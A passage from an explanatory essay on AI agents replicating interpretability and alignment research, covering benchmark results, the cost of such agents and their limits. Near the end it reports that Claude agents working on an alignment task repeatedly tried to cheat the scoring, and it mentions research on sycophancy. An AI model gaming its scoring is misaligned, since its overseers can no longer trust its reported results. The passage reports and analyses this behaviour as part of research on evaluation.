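The gains were also smaller in old code. Developers who adopted AI tools increased their output by 44% in repositories created since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, and that smaller rise could be due to chance. The newer repositories also used more modern technology, so age may not be the cause of the difference. Still, repairing a neglected library may not go as quickly as Bun's port did.

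### Repeating published experiments with agents

Agents have also repeated published interpretability research. *Mechanist* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built for this kind of work and tested on 16 recent papers. The system received each paper's claim, but not the paper or its code, and had to design and run an experiment to test the claim. Three human experts scored how well it used data, designed and ran the experiment, and analysed the results.

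Mechanist scored between 83% and 92% on these four measures, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Code on all of them. The gap was wider on safety papers, where Mechanist scored 67.4% and Claude Code 48.2%. These scores measure the quality of the work, not the share of claims that held up. Wang and colleagues were testing their own system, and the safety figures are rough because they come from only 16 papers on nine topics.

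Agents do worse when they must reproduce the whole result. In *PAPERBENCHX* (Wu, Tu and colleagues, 2026), the best of ten agent set-ups fully reproduced only 14% of 93 tasks from 12 research areas, although it scored 59% when partial work counted. The agents were weakest at checking their own results. Training may improve replication. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026) reports that a small model trained on replication tasks, directing a much larger coding agent, gets better results than the larger agent alone.

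*The Story is Not the Science* (2026) describes a case in which one agent repeated a study of how a language model completes acronyms, and a second agent reran the first one's work. The second agent found a similar set of components, but in all three runs one score was 0.72 instead of 0.66. An agent can detect such a gap with little effort, but a person then has to find out whether it comes from the software, the method or the original report.

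An agent's agreement with a published explanation isn't proof either. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) warns that such agreement can hide deeper problems, since an agent's explanations may vary between runs and the right answer is often unknown. The agent's underlying model may also have been trained on the published explanation.

### Choosing which leads to revive

To rule out that last problem, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) used two unpublished papers in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* One, partly by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a model's data have changed. The team gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 each paper's research question, six days, $3,000 in model credits and access to GPUs. The original researchers then reviewed what the agent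 wrote.

The agents did all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, with almost no technical help. They also wrote a single script that reruns every result, which many human researchers don't provide. But the reviewers rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. A repeat of one experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar outcome.

The agents failed despite starting with sensible ideas similar to the researchers' own. They tested these ideas on small or artificial datasets, gave up the most ambitious ones within ten hours, and finished with more than half of their credits unspent. A funder who used similar agents to sort through orphaned findings might wrongly conclude that good leads had failed.

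Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers had their own answers to the same questions and knew that an AI had written the submissions. Kirgis and colleagues plan to test newer models. Their results are consistent with Anthropic's experience of agents that look for ways to correct bad behaviour in models.

Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that automated research agents closed 65% of the safety gap in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 within 60 hours, compared with 72% for the released model. The agents mostly improved methods that were already popular with researchers. For sycophancy, a model's habit of telling users what they want to hear, 98% of the proposals used the same published technique. Agents that follow the literature this closely are unlikely to choose a neglected finding unless someone points them to it.

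Success on a measurable task can also mislead. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* describes nine copies of Claude that outperformed human researchers in five days. When Anthropic applied the winning method to one of its production models, the improvement wasn't statistically significant. The agents had repeatedly tried to cheat the scoring.

People still have to choose which old findings to revisit and take responsibility for the conclusions. A funder could pay a researcher for a month to pick ten abandoned findings, have agents rerun them, and sign the reports. At the TransformerLens rate, the researcher would cost $7,500. If each finding used the full $3,000 in credits that Kirgis and colleagues allowed, the agents would cost another $30,000, not including GPUs. The researcher would also need time to discuss failures with the original authors, who may remember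 details that were never in the code.
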